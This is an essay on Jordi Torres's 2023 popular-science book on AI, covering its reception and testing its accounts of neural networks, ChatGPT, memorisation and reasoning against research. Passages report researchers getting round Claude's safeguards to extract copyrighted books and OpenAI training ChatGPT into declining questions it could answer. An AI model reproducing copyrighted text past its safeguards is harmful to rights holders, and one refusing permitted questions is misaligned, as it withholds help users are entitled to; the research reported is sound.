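# Jordi Torres's "La inteligencia artificial explicada a los humanos" (2023)

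## The book, its author and its reception in Spain

*La inteligencia artificial explicada a los humanos* ("Artificial Intelligence Explained to Humans") is a 136-page introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for readers without technical training. Its author, Jordi Torres, is a professor of computer architecture at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona and a researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre. The book appeared in September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI accessible to the general public. It covers the history of the field up to that point, then discusses what AI lacks, the damage it can do and how Europe should respond.

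### Torres and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

Torres, born in Barcelona in 1964, has taught at UPC for more than three decades. In 2005 he joined the founding team of BSC. According to his *About The Author*, he set up and led a research group in the computer science department there. He has more than 200 scientific publications. His earlier books include technical works on big data, cloud computing and AI. BSC announced one of them as the first book in Spanish on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and reward.

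*Jordi Torres Viñals* (2023), a biographical note from the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB), describes Torres as an adviser to BSC's management whose task is to strengthen communication about its research. In 2022 and 2023 he ran a slot called "IA de la mà del BSC" (roughly, "AI, guided by BSC") on the radio programme *Avui sortim*.

In *Supercomputing Basics*, a chapter of his later textbook *Supercomputing for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Torres defines a supercomputer as a computing system far more capable than ordinary desktops and laptops. He adds that the definition shifts with time, since a laptop of today might outperform a supercomputer from a few decades ago. MareNostrum 1, which BSC installed in 2005, filled a chapel of some 160 square metres and was then the fourth fastest computer in the world. Its successor MareNostrum 5 has a section for AI work with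 4,480 accelerator chips, processors that do many of a neural network's calculations at once. (A neural network is a program made of many small calculating units whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples.) Each chip measures less than ten square centimetres, and BSC rates each at twice the power of MareNostrum 1, so together they would equal nearly 9,000 of the 2005 machines.

### Publication

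Plataforma Editorial, a Barcelona publisher, put the book on sale on 6 September 2023 at 15 euros, according to its press note *La intel·ligència artificial explicada als humans* (2023). The Catalan edition, *La intel·ligència artificial explicada als humans* (2023), came out the same month with the same eight chapters and almost identical page numbers. Both editions open with a prologue by Mateo Valero, the director of BSC.

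The centre's part in the book went beyond the prologue. BSC's announcement describes the book as "produced by" the centre and "written by" Torres, but does not explain what the production involved. It also presents the book as BSC's own exploration of supercomputing as the driving force behind AI. The book is therefore part of the outreach of an institution with a stake in the subject, which affects how a reader should take its central historical claim.

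Torres told Rada (2024), in *Tenemos que pensar en cómo controlar la IA porque es muy potente*, an interview for the Spanish science news agency SINC, that he finished the text at the end of May 2023, some months before publication. In his view, the most important events around ChatGPT had already happened by then. He has since added anecdotes on his website. The book describes MareNostrum 5 as already in operation during 2023, but BSC was still installing the machine in mid-September.

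A free sample with the publisher's watermark contains the table of contents, the preface (pages 19–23) and chapter 5 (pages 73–83). Public evidence about the other chapters is limited to their headings and what Torres has said about them in interviews.

### Why he wrote it

The preface begins in late 2022, when anyone with an internet connection became able to generate texts and images that were hard to tell from human work. Torres sees public opinion splitting between those who consider AI an ally that will help solve society's great problems and those who consider it an enemy of humanity. He suggests that science fiction about rebellious machines may have influenced the second group. Torres himself believes that any powerful tool can help or harm, depending on who uses it and for what purpose.

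That description of the second camp is too narrow, because some of the alarm came from inside the field, and science fiction doesn't explain that alarm well. As Torres himself reminded Rada, a group of AI experts signed a letter in 2023, before he finished the text, asking for a six-month moratorium on more powerful systems.

Torres blames much of the public's confusion about AI on those who explain it. Experts tend to use language that is too technical, while popularisers have to convey the essence of the subject in clear words, which he thinks may be difficult or even impossible. Readers end up uneasy and too often give up. Many people use AI every day, when they browse the web or open a phone app, without knowing that it shapes what they do, and Torres thinks this ignorance leaves them powerless against its influence. He concludes that everyone has a right to understand AI and form an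 opinion of it. People who understand it can weigh its risks and advantages and help steer its development.

Torres's remedy is to generalise without giving up scientific rigour. He promises plain language, a chronological story and familiar examples. Chapter 5, for example, compares ChatGPT with the word suggestions in WhatsApp and closes with five bullet points that answer the question in its title.

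Torres also writes, more urgently, in the preface that humanity and AI have begun a "coevolution" with no way back, and that AI will not wait for human beings. This fits poorly with the comparison of AI to a tool, because people can decline to use a tool, whereas Torres treats adoption as settled and leaves open only its terms. He invites readers to reflect on what kind of AI people want, and the last of his chapter questions is whether they could do without it at all.

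### Eight questions and four paradigms

Each chapter takes a question for its title:

1. Is AI displacing human beings?
2. How did the first AI come about?
3. How did an AI begin to learn from humans?
4. How did an AI manage to learn by itself?
5. How has an AI managed to be creative?
6. Will an AI ever be able to think?
7. Should the impact of present-day AI worry us?
8. Can we do without AI?

Plataforma Editorial marketed the book as a kind of biography of AI. That description fits chapters 2 to 5 well, because they cover the field's history from its beginnings to ChatGPT. Each of these chapters introduces one of four "paradigms", Torres's word for the successive ways of building AI.

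Chapter 2 covers knowledge-based AI and tells the story of a machine's victory over a human at chess. The term usually refers to programs that work from facts and rules that people have written down. Chapter 3 moves to AI based on data, in which the program finds the patterns itself. In one of the book's examples, a neural network learns from labelled pictures whether an image contains a cat. Chapter 4 covers AI that learns from experience, as when a program improves at a game by playing it. Chapter 5 closes with the fourth paradigm, "brute force", which is Torres's name for neural networks with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These networks need huge quantities of data and large-scale supercomputers, and Torres points out that very few organisations can afford such resources.

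Torres's four paradigms (knowledge, data, experience and brute force) give a newcomer a clear order of events, but the fourth is different in kind. The first three are sources of a program's abilities, whereas brute force is a matter of scale. ChatGPT, the book's main example of brute force, learned from data, and chapter 5 explains that OpenAI then refined it with reinforcement learning and human feedback, which belongs under experience. A reader who took the paradigms as four separate technologies would be misled, and Torres himself calls them the result of an effort to generalise.

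### Computing power as the pace-setter

Torres attributes the progress of these paradigms to better algorithms (the step-by-step procedures a program follows), large quantities of data, and computing power. He ranks computing power first, writing in the preface that it has set the pace of AI's growth and that research in supercomputing therefore helps explain where AI came from and where it may go.

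In chapter 5, Torres explains that training a neural network divides well into calculations that many chips can do at the same time. His example is a Google translation network with 600 billion parameters, which would have taken 22 years to train on a single accelerator chip but took four days on 2,048. He adds that the computing needed to train text-generating systems had recently been doubling every three or four months, an eight- to sixteenfold increase in a year. He also told Rada that the good mathematical ideas already existed in the 1980s but no machine could run them in a reasonable time, and that neural networks proved their worth only in 2012, in an image-recognition competition.

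All this is a good argument that modern AI could not have developed without such machines. It is harder to show that computing power mattered more than the other two drivers, and Torres gave a counterexample in the same interview. He traced the current contest between the large technology companies to a 2017 Google paper on the transformer, a new design for neural networks, and called it a change of paradigm that nothing since had matched. The transformer is an advance in algorithms, but it became so productive because companies could train it at enormous scale. The effects of the two drivers are therefore hard to separate, and ranking them is partly a choice of emphasis. BSC has an obvious interest in emphasizing computing power, because it bases its case for public investment on supercomputing.

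### Reception

Spanish and Catalan media covered the book through interviews, excerpts and event notices. No signed critical review or sales figure has turned up, so the coverage shows interest in the book but does not assess it. Bueno (2023), in a signed review in *Viure en xarxa* in autumn 2023, recommended a competing title, *100 coses que cal saber sobre intel·ligència artificial* ("100 Things to Know about Artificial Intelligence") by Ramon López de Mántaras, a research professor at Spain's national research council. That review mostly lists the questions the book takes up.

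The launch, held at the CCCB on 14 September 2023, was a debate titled *The Paths of Artificial Intelligence*. BSC reported an audience of 400 in its English notice and 500 in its Catalan one. Torres spoke alongside three colleagues from his two institutions: Valero; Alfonso Valencia, who heads BSC's life sciences department; and Karina Gibert, who directs an AI research centre at UPC. The journalist Pere Buhigas moderated.

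Valero restated the book's thesis, crediting "chips, data and computers" with ending AI's long winter. Valencia put more weight on data quality, in which he saw both AI's promise and its risk. Gibert insisted that people, never the systems, should make the decisions. They differed in emphasis, but BSC's notices record no objection to the book. Punt TIC, a Catalan government network, had announced the event. Pep Canals, who attended, recommended the video as entertaining and illustrative in Canals (2023), *Vídeo de la xerrada al CCCB*, but his recommendation covers only the talk, not the book.

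The debate was also a prelude to an exhibition on AI that BSC and the CCCB co-produced and opened that October. Torres was its scientific adviser and contributed to the catalogue (Nacenta, Torres Viñals and colleagues, 2023). The catalogue's description repeats the lines about powerful tools from the book's preface almost word for word. Part of the book's message therefore reached the public through an exhibition that the book's author and producer had helped to make.

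Press interviewers challenged Torres somewhat more. El Periódico (2023) printed its interview with him on 29 September, beside a report on the European Union's planned AI law. The interviewer asked whether systems like ChatGPT are "stochastic parrots", a critics' term for programs that produce likely sequences of words without understanding them, and Torres agreed that they are. The interviewer also asked, more pointedly, whether technology companies' warnings of a threat to humanity are a smokescreen. Torres said he had little trust in some of the people behind the warnings, but he was himself worried about present uses of AI. The paper's opinion pages also carried a short item that described the book as popular science without evaluating it.

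TELOS, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, went furthest in adopting Torres's words. Issue 123 (November 2023) has a page of short unsigned statements, credited at the foot to the book and to conversations with Torres. The credit covers the whole page, so readers cannot tell which statements come from the book and which from the conversations, although those on powerful tools and on coevolution closely match the book's preface. Another statement names the three drivers but omits the claim that computing power set the pace. In *Presentación* (Zafra, 2023), in the same issue, the magazine's director raises existential risks and the possibility that companies lose control of their systems, without comparing these concerns with Torres's calmer view.

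Torres also appeared on *Els Matins*, the morning programme of the Catalan public channel TV3. The link in BSC's notice of the broadcast includes the book's title and describes him as explaining the basic concepts and context of AI, which suggests he was there more to teach viewers than to face critical questions.

Rada's interview for SINC in March 2024 was the most searching. He introduced the book as an enjoyable and disturbing account, then questioned Torres about the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, the electricity that AI consumes, and how to regulate ethically when ethical standards differ between cultures. He also raised the technology writer Marta Peirano's argument that industry leaders ask for rules that would protect their own dominance. Rada challenged Torres's opinions on policy but mostly asked him to explain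 the technical material.

When asked about the book's boldest claim, that AI will transform human history more than the Industrial Revolution did, Torres acknowledged that the editor had worked to emphasize what he thinks and says, and added that as a scientist he does not usually write headlines. The preface is milder and calls AI one of the greatest revolutions humanity has experienced. When El Periódico credited him with the view that it would be the greatest, he said the world would change a great deal but he did not know whether AI alone would be the cause.

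Torres still defended the stronger version to Rada. He argued that AI is a more powerful tool than any before it because it automates intellectual and creative work, whereas earlier automation had affected only people on production lines. He expected his own computing students to feel the effect directly, since machines already knew how to program and he was himself asking ChatGPT for help with some routines. This argument addresses only the range of jobs AI can affect. To support a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, he would also have had to show how far AI raises output and living standards, and he offered Rada no evidence on either.

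## How the book explains neural networks and ChatGPT

Torres explains ChatGPT as a very simple calculation that a computer repeats an enormous number of times and corrects using examples. He described the calculation to Rada, and chapter 5 of the book shows how it produces text.

### The artificial neuron

Torres told Rada that biological and artificial neurons are nothing alike, although he finds the shared vocabulary helpful. An artificial neuron receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies one more small operation to the total. In his description, it then outputs a 0 or a 1, much as a biological neuron either fires or doesn't.

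Suppose a neuron receives 1, 0 and 1 from three others, and its weights are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2. The weighted sum is (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.8) + (1 × −0.2) = 0.3. If the neuron outputs a 1 only when the sum exceeds 0.4, the output is 0. Raising the first weight to 0.7 brings the sum to 0.5, and the same inputs now produce a 1. The weights are parameters of the network, and training changes them, so no programmer has to write a rule for every case.

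The 0-or-1 output comes from an early version of the artificial neuron. Carrillo (2026), in *IA tras bambalinas*, traces the neuron to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and its ability to learn to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957. Modern networks mostly use graded outputs. The Google translation network in chapter 5, which Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues describe in *GShard* (2020), has neurons that turn negative sums into 0 and pass positive sums on unchanged. Such a neuron would output 0.3 in the example above, and 0.35 if the first weight rose slightly to 0.55. Torres's neuron would output 0 both times, so its output would not show that the change was a step in the right direction. Training by small corrections depends on that information. A lay reader loses little from this simplification except an explanation of why the correction method works.

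### From a hidden word to a whole text

The technical account in Chapter 5 begins with language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Torres writes that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, pays attention to different parts of a sentence and relates them to one another, so that it can use context to determine what a word means. He leaves out the mechanism, which is another weighted sum. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give to the words before it and combines their information in those proportions. In "the river burst its bank", a large weight on "river" helps the network distinguish this "bank" from the financial kind.

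Torres explains that a program trains the network by hiding a word, running the network to predict it, comparing the prediction with the real word and adjusting the parameters. He likens this to his earlier example of the network that recognises cats, but here nobody has to label anything, because the hidden word is the answer. Almost any text can therefore be used for training.

Torres gave Rada the example that "Obama" follows "Barack". Given "Barack", an untrained network might assign "Obama" a probability of 1 per cent. The training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have raised that probability, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. After many sentences containing the name, the probability approaches 100 per cent. Torres joked that his own name had appeared too rarely for ChatGPT to say anything reliable about him.

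GPT gets only the text before the word it must predict, which allows it to write, whereas "hiding" a word suggests that it also gets the text after the gap. The user's question serves as the beginning of a text, and the network predicts what comes next, adds it and runs again. Torres describes this loop clearly, though he speaks of words where GPT works with tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. He also told Rada that ChatGPT chooses whatever is statistically most probable, but such systems usually draw at random from the most likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

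The chapter is more misleading where Torres writes that the probabilities come from a large selection of texts in which the program looks for the words that most often accompany each word. That would describe a table of counts, but GPT has no such table and does not consult its training texts when it answers. A table would also fail on most sentences of ordinary length, because their exact sequences of words have never occurred before and would have a count of zero. A neural network can handle new sentences because it treats similar contexts in similar ways.

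Torres's comparison of ChatGPT with WhatsApp's word suggestions describes the task fairly, since both continue a text, but it badly understates the range of a large model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). From instructions or a few examples in that window, GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic or use an invented word correctly after one definition, all without any change to its parameters. Torres himself points out that GPT-3 learned to write acceptable code although nobody had set out to teach it. He uses the comparison mainly to argue that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes, a claim he develops in chapter 6.

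Understanding AI's *Grandes modelos de lenguaje (LLM)*, another explanation in Spanish for lay readers, opens with the complaint that most accounts stop at "predict the next word". Torres goes somewhat further by covering attention and how training corrects a model's parameters, but he does not explain how learning to predict words enables a model to program.

### The GPT figures

Torres gives 117 million parameters for the first GPT (2018), 1.5 billion for GPT-2 (2019) and more than 175 billion for GPT-3 (2020). Brown and colleagues give 175 billion for GPT-3, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 100 million for the first GPT, which is evidently a rounded figure.

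Torres says GPT-3 was "a hundred times more powerful" than GPT-2, but the hundredfold increase is in parameters, which rose from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, a factor of about 117. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters upwards, and found that performance generally improved with size, but it does not rise in proportion to size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers gave a model of 1.3 billion parameters further training based on people's judgements. Raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

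To convey the scale of the training material, Torres says that the whole of Wikipedia made up around 3 per cent of it. That is the correct share of the text GPT-3 processed during training, but it covers only the English Wikipedia and counts repeated text. Brown and colleagues collected about 499 billion tokens, of which Wikipedia supplied 3 billion, or 0.6 per cent. They rated Wikipedia highly and trained the model on it 3.4 times over, but used less than half of their main collection of web pages. Readers who take Torres's figure as a measure of size will think the whole collection was some 33 times as large as Wikipedia, when it was about 166 times as large as the English edition.

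### The compressed copy

Torres's main analogy treats the parameters as a compressed version of all the knowledge in the training material. Encoding converts a file to a more compact format, and decoding reverses this. Torres writes that ChatGPT is decoding when it generates text. The compact copy doesn't store the exact sequence of words, and some information is inevitably lost, so decoding produces an approximation in equivalent, grammatical text. He told Rada that the result is like a compressed image, where software has to work out the missing pixels and usually does so well, but sometimes distorts the picture.

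The image is a better comparison than the file, because many ways of compressing a file, such as ZIP, restore every character. It also explains why ChatGPT's errors are so fluent, which puzzles new users. A network may have lost the date of a minor battle but kept the general form of sentences about battles. It then fills the gap with a plausible date, and readers can't detect the error from the wording.

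Measurements support the idea of limited room. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. At that rate GPT-3 could hold about 79 gigabytes, while the web pages used in its training came to roughly 250 gigabytes, not counting books and Wikipedia. This is only a rough guide, because the largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, was much smaller than GPT-3. They also found that once a model has filled its capacity, it memorises less of the particular texts and begins to generalise, which file compression does not do. It captures patterns that also hold for texts it has never processed.

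Torres's statement about exact sequences is less accurate. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model's parameters encode a piece of training text, from extraction, in which the model reproduces it. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches can arise by chance.

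Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied that standard to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book. A long match is improbable unless the model assigns a very high probability to every token. Even at 90 per cent per token, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability of an exact match was at least 0.1 per cent.

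Meta's Llama 3.1 70B far exceeded that threshold. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with a probability of at least 1 per cent covered 91 per cent. The researchers got the model to produce nearly the entire book starting from the first few words. They also tested books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold, so lucky guessing can't explain the other results.

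For most text, though, Torres is right. The same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from the collection that contained these books, and most of the models had not memorised most of the 200 titles. Texts that are repeated often seem to be the most likely to be memorised. Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few famous quotations, including one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The repetition that trains a network to put "Obama" after "Barack" can also lead it to memorise his sentences word for word.

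*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes an intermediate case, a passage that the tested model had no measurable chance of copying exactly but about an 86 per cent chance of copying to within five small edits. Such a near-copy resembles Torres's approximate copy, although it is much closer to the original wording than his term "equivalent" would suggest.

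Safeguards in commercial chatbots have not always prevented copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 77 per cent of the same Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 without having to get round any safeguards. They recovered 96 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, yielded 10 per cent or less. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a German court held that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

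*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper from March 2026, made the still more dramatic but less trustworthy claim that models given some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Cooper objects that the measure counted matches as short as five words, pooled from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contained. Cooper also objects that the prompts included detailed summaries, which could leak the original wording, but accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

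Torres could have known in 2023 that his rule had exceptions, because Ouyang and colleagues had already listed leaks of private training data among the documented harms of language models. His analogy needs only a small correction to say that the compression is very uneven and leaves a few texts almost intact.

### Human feedback and filtering

Next-word training left GPT-3 with much of the misinformation and bias of the internet. Torres says this is why OpenAI added human feedback for ChatGPT. He does not describe the procedure, which Ouyang and colleagues had developed for an earlier system called InstructGPT.

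The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample requests for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's parameters to raise its scores. Because the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors, a limited number of human rankings can guide a much larger number of answers.

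OpenAI (2022) used the same method for ChatGPT, starting from a model in the later GPT-3.5 series. The trainers wrote the conversations themselves, playing both the user and the assistant, whereas Torres writes that the new version drew on conversations between people.

The method brought mixed results on the problems Torres names. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT still gave plausible but wrong answers. It pointed to a cause outside the compression analogy, the lack of a source of truth to check against during reinforcement learning. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions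 that it could answer correctly. Torres saw something like this caution when the chatbot told Rada that it had no information about him. He called the reply an escape answer that human trainers had tuned.

The summary at the end of chapter 5 presents human feedback as a way to avoid absorbing misinformation and bias. This gets the order wrong, because the model has already absorbed them before it receives feedback. Feedback changes what the model tends to produce, but may leave much of what it absorbed intact. Ahmed and colleagues showed how much can remain when they got past Claude's safeguards and recovered passages from published books.

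Torres also claims that the only solution so far to the "dirt" in internet data is for people to filter it by hand, citing GPT-3 as the example. Brown and colleagues did most of GPT-3's filtering automatically. They trained a program to distinguish selected, good-quality texts from raw web pages, used its scores to decide which pages to keep, and removed near-duplicates with other software. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, far too much for any team to read. Torres is right that plenty of dirt got through, because the program scored pages on their resemblance to good sources rather than their accuracy.

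By 2026 developers were filtering training text automatically, using language models as well as people to judge answers during later training, and screening requests and replies while a system was in use. People still write the rules and check the results, which supports Torres's broader remark that humans are heavily involved in training. However, hand filtering was never the only remedy, and evidence from Ahmed and colleagues suggests that the newer safeguards also let some unwanted content through.

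### Twenty-two years in four days

Torres's example of brute-force AI is a translation network that Google trained in four days on 2,048 chips. At that rate, a single chip would need about 22 years.

Lepikhin and colleagues give the same total, but in core-years. They write of 2,048 accelerators in their summary but 2,048 cores in their detailed accounting, and a chip of the type they used has two cores. On the detailed figures, Google needed 1,024 chips and about 11 chip-years. One chip could not have done the job however long it ran, because a network of that size does not fit in its memory. As a measure of total work, though, the 22 years convey the value of parallel computing well.

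Torres wrongly treats the 22 years as the computing that 600 billion parameters require. Lepikhin and colleagues compared the network with an older design of 2.3 billion parameters, which took six weeks to train on 2,048 cores, or 235.5 core-years, and translated less well. The larger network had about 260 times as many parameters but needed less than a tenth of the computing. Its designers divided parts of it into many sub-networks, called experts, and sent each token to at most two of them, so most of the parameters were idle at any given moment. When they enlarged this design sixteenfold, from 37.5 billion parameters to 600 billion, the computing rose only 3.6 times.

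Few organisations could have assembled even 1,024 such chips, so the example supports Torres's point about who can afford this kind of AI. But the saving came from a better algorithm, so the example illustrates brute force poorly and weakens his case for ranking computing power above the other drivers of progress.

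## What the book says AI cannot do

Torres expects AI to change everything, but he has a low opinion of its intelligence. Chapter 6, "Will an AI ever be able to think?", discusses AI's lack of common sense, then the need for new kinds of algorithm, and finally the researchers' "Holy Grail". He gives his reasons in chapter 5, and in interviews and an article from the six months after publication.

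### Abilities without comprehension

Torres writes in chapter 5 that ChatGPT cannot yet read a book, if reading means grasping what the book is about. In Sales (2023), *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, a set of TELOS interviews with Spanish experts, he said that current AI has only "abilities without comprehension". He thinks an algorithm can become very skilled at a particular task while understanding nothing of what it does. When El Periódico asked him about the "stochastic parrots" comparison, he answered that AI is like a parrot that speaks very well but understands neither its own words nor causality.

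Torres takes his example of causality from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Cockerels crow around sunrise, so each event is good evidence of the other. In an article for the business publication Món Empresarial in March 2024, Torres argues that AI can detect this correlation but cannot tell which event causes the other. In Pearl's notation, P(sunrise | crowing) is the probability of a sunrise when someone hears a cockerel, which is high. P(sunrise | do(crowing)) is the probability when someone makes the cockerel crow at an arbitrary hour, which is no higher than it would otherwise be. Records of past mornings are enough to estimate the first probability, but the second requires an experiment or some assumption about what causes what.

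Torres's case is strongest on causation, because a language model in next-word training learns only from records and cannot run experiments to test what causes what. Torres concludes that building AI with common sense and a grasp of causes would take several Einsteins, if anyone ever achieves it, a remark he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

In the version Torres gave Rada, the Einsteins are also needed for self-awareness and the capacity to reason. This combines three claims that need separate evidence: whether a model's words connect to anything beyond other words (understanding), whether it reaches correct conclusions on new problems (reasoning), and whether it experiences anything (consciousness). A system might reason well without experiencing anything, and a newborn baby presumably has experiences but can't reason much. The meanings of these words shift easily. Zafra writes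 in a TELOS editorial that machines can think but only humans can feel, while a statement in the same issue, credited to Torres's book and conversations, says that even the most advanced AI cannot think.

### Meaning from text alone

Ramon López de Mántaras, the Catalan AI pioneer whose introductory book competed with Torres's, holds a similar view and argues for it more fully. He told Terminàlia, a Catalan terminology journal, that he largely agrees with the linguist Emily Bender's description of language models as parrots. He relies on Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a word's form and its meaning. Language models train only on forms, so he sees no way for them to learn meanings. They understand language only if understanding means producing text that people find coherent, a definition he considers superficial. A robot body might help, because an AI that could experiment on the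 world could begin to connect words with things.

López de Mántaras (2024), in *¿Es realmente inteligente la IA?*, gives everyday examples of what he means by common sense. Children are born years after their parents. To move an object tied to a string, you pull the string rather than push it. If someone pricks an apple with a needle and "it" then has a hole, "it" is the apple. People rarely write such things down, so a system that learned from writing probably has gaps in its common sense.

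Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued by contrast that prediction itself requires a model to represent the world. He made this case in interviews in March 2023, while Torres was finishing his text. Suppose a detective novel ends with "the murderer is" and a name. To predict the name reliably, a model must have kept track of the characters, the clues and the alibis, not just which words usually go together.

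*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on the board game Othello. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could tell from the network's internal activity which squares each player held. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. In this case, the network had learned the structure behind the moves from form alone.

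*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the answer became "Sacramento". When writing rhymed verse, the model selected a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these findings are far from a full account of how the model works.

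Other results favour Torres. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted them accurately. They then trained it further to output the force acting on each planet, but the formula that best matched its answers was nonsense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity.

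Good prediction can therefore produce a working model of its subject, but doesn't guarantee one. Torres partly concedes this in chapter 5, where he calls the neural network a limited model of the world. "Limited" is defensible, but his statement to Sales that the algorithms understand absolutely nothing of what they do is not. The common-sense claim was also too sweeping when he made it. The WinoGrande test uses puzzles like the one about the apple, in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), against about 94 per cent for people. López de Mántaras's claim about bodies is better supported. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia who is more impressed by current systems, said in TELOS's *José Hernández-Orallo* that progress was slower in robotics, especially in moving through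 complex spaces and handling objects.

### Causes and proofs

Any current chatbot can explain that sunrise makes the cockerel crow, but this proves little about whether it can reason about causes, because countless texts contain the explanation. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of paired variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. A method based on the model was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier algorithms, which worked from measurements of the variables. Zečević, Willig and colleagues objected in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that such models may only repeat causal facts that people have already written down.

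To avoid this objection, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, replaced familiar content with variables named A, B, C and so on. They described correlations among the variables and asked whether a given causal conclusion followed. The seventeen language models they tested scored barely above chance. Extra training raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. So in 2023 Torres was largely right about causal inference from unfamiliar data, but wrong if he meant that AI could not answer the question about the cockerel.

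Newer models weaken even this part of his claim. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, ran the same test on models from OpenAI and DeepSeek that work through a problem at length before answering. These did much better than conventional models, and dividing the task into stages improved the results further. Agents, which are language models that carry out sequences of actions, can also intervene. For example, an agent can change one line of a program and rerun it to see whether the fault disappears, which is the kind of experiment Pearl's notation describes.

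The most striking evidence about reasoning came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and no text contained a proof that Claude could repeat. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so fluent wording cannot hide a mistake. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him saying that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

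A proof involves no causes or physical objects, so this result is weak evidence of how AI would handle the cockerel and string examples. It does show that Torres's statement about the capacity to reason no longer holds. He could reply that the training methods developed since 2023 are the disruptive inventions he was asking for. But one of the most important, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, extends the learning from experience that he covers in chapter 4, so it is unlikely to be the kind of invention that would take several Einsteins.

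In ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicts that people will be the ones who fail to understand things AI asserts, just as rats fail to understand prime numbers. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. But a version of 76,000 lines followed within days, so an unreadable result need not stay unreadable.

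### Consciousness

Torres told Rada that conscious AI does not exist, that nothing suggests it will exist soon, and that it is impossible with current technology. The Riemann proof cannot test this claim, because a proof is valid or invalid whether or not its author felt anything while producing it. The causal puzzles and the Othello boards cannot test it either, for the same reason.

Asking the model does not help much either, because it learned to talk about experience from people who have it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but internally it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. A later experiment by Lindsey, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), had more mixed results. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into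 a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that it has some access to its own internal states, though such access could exist without any experience.

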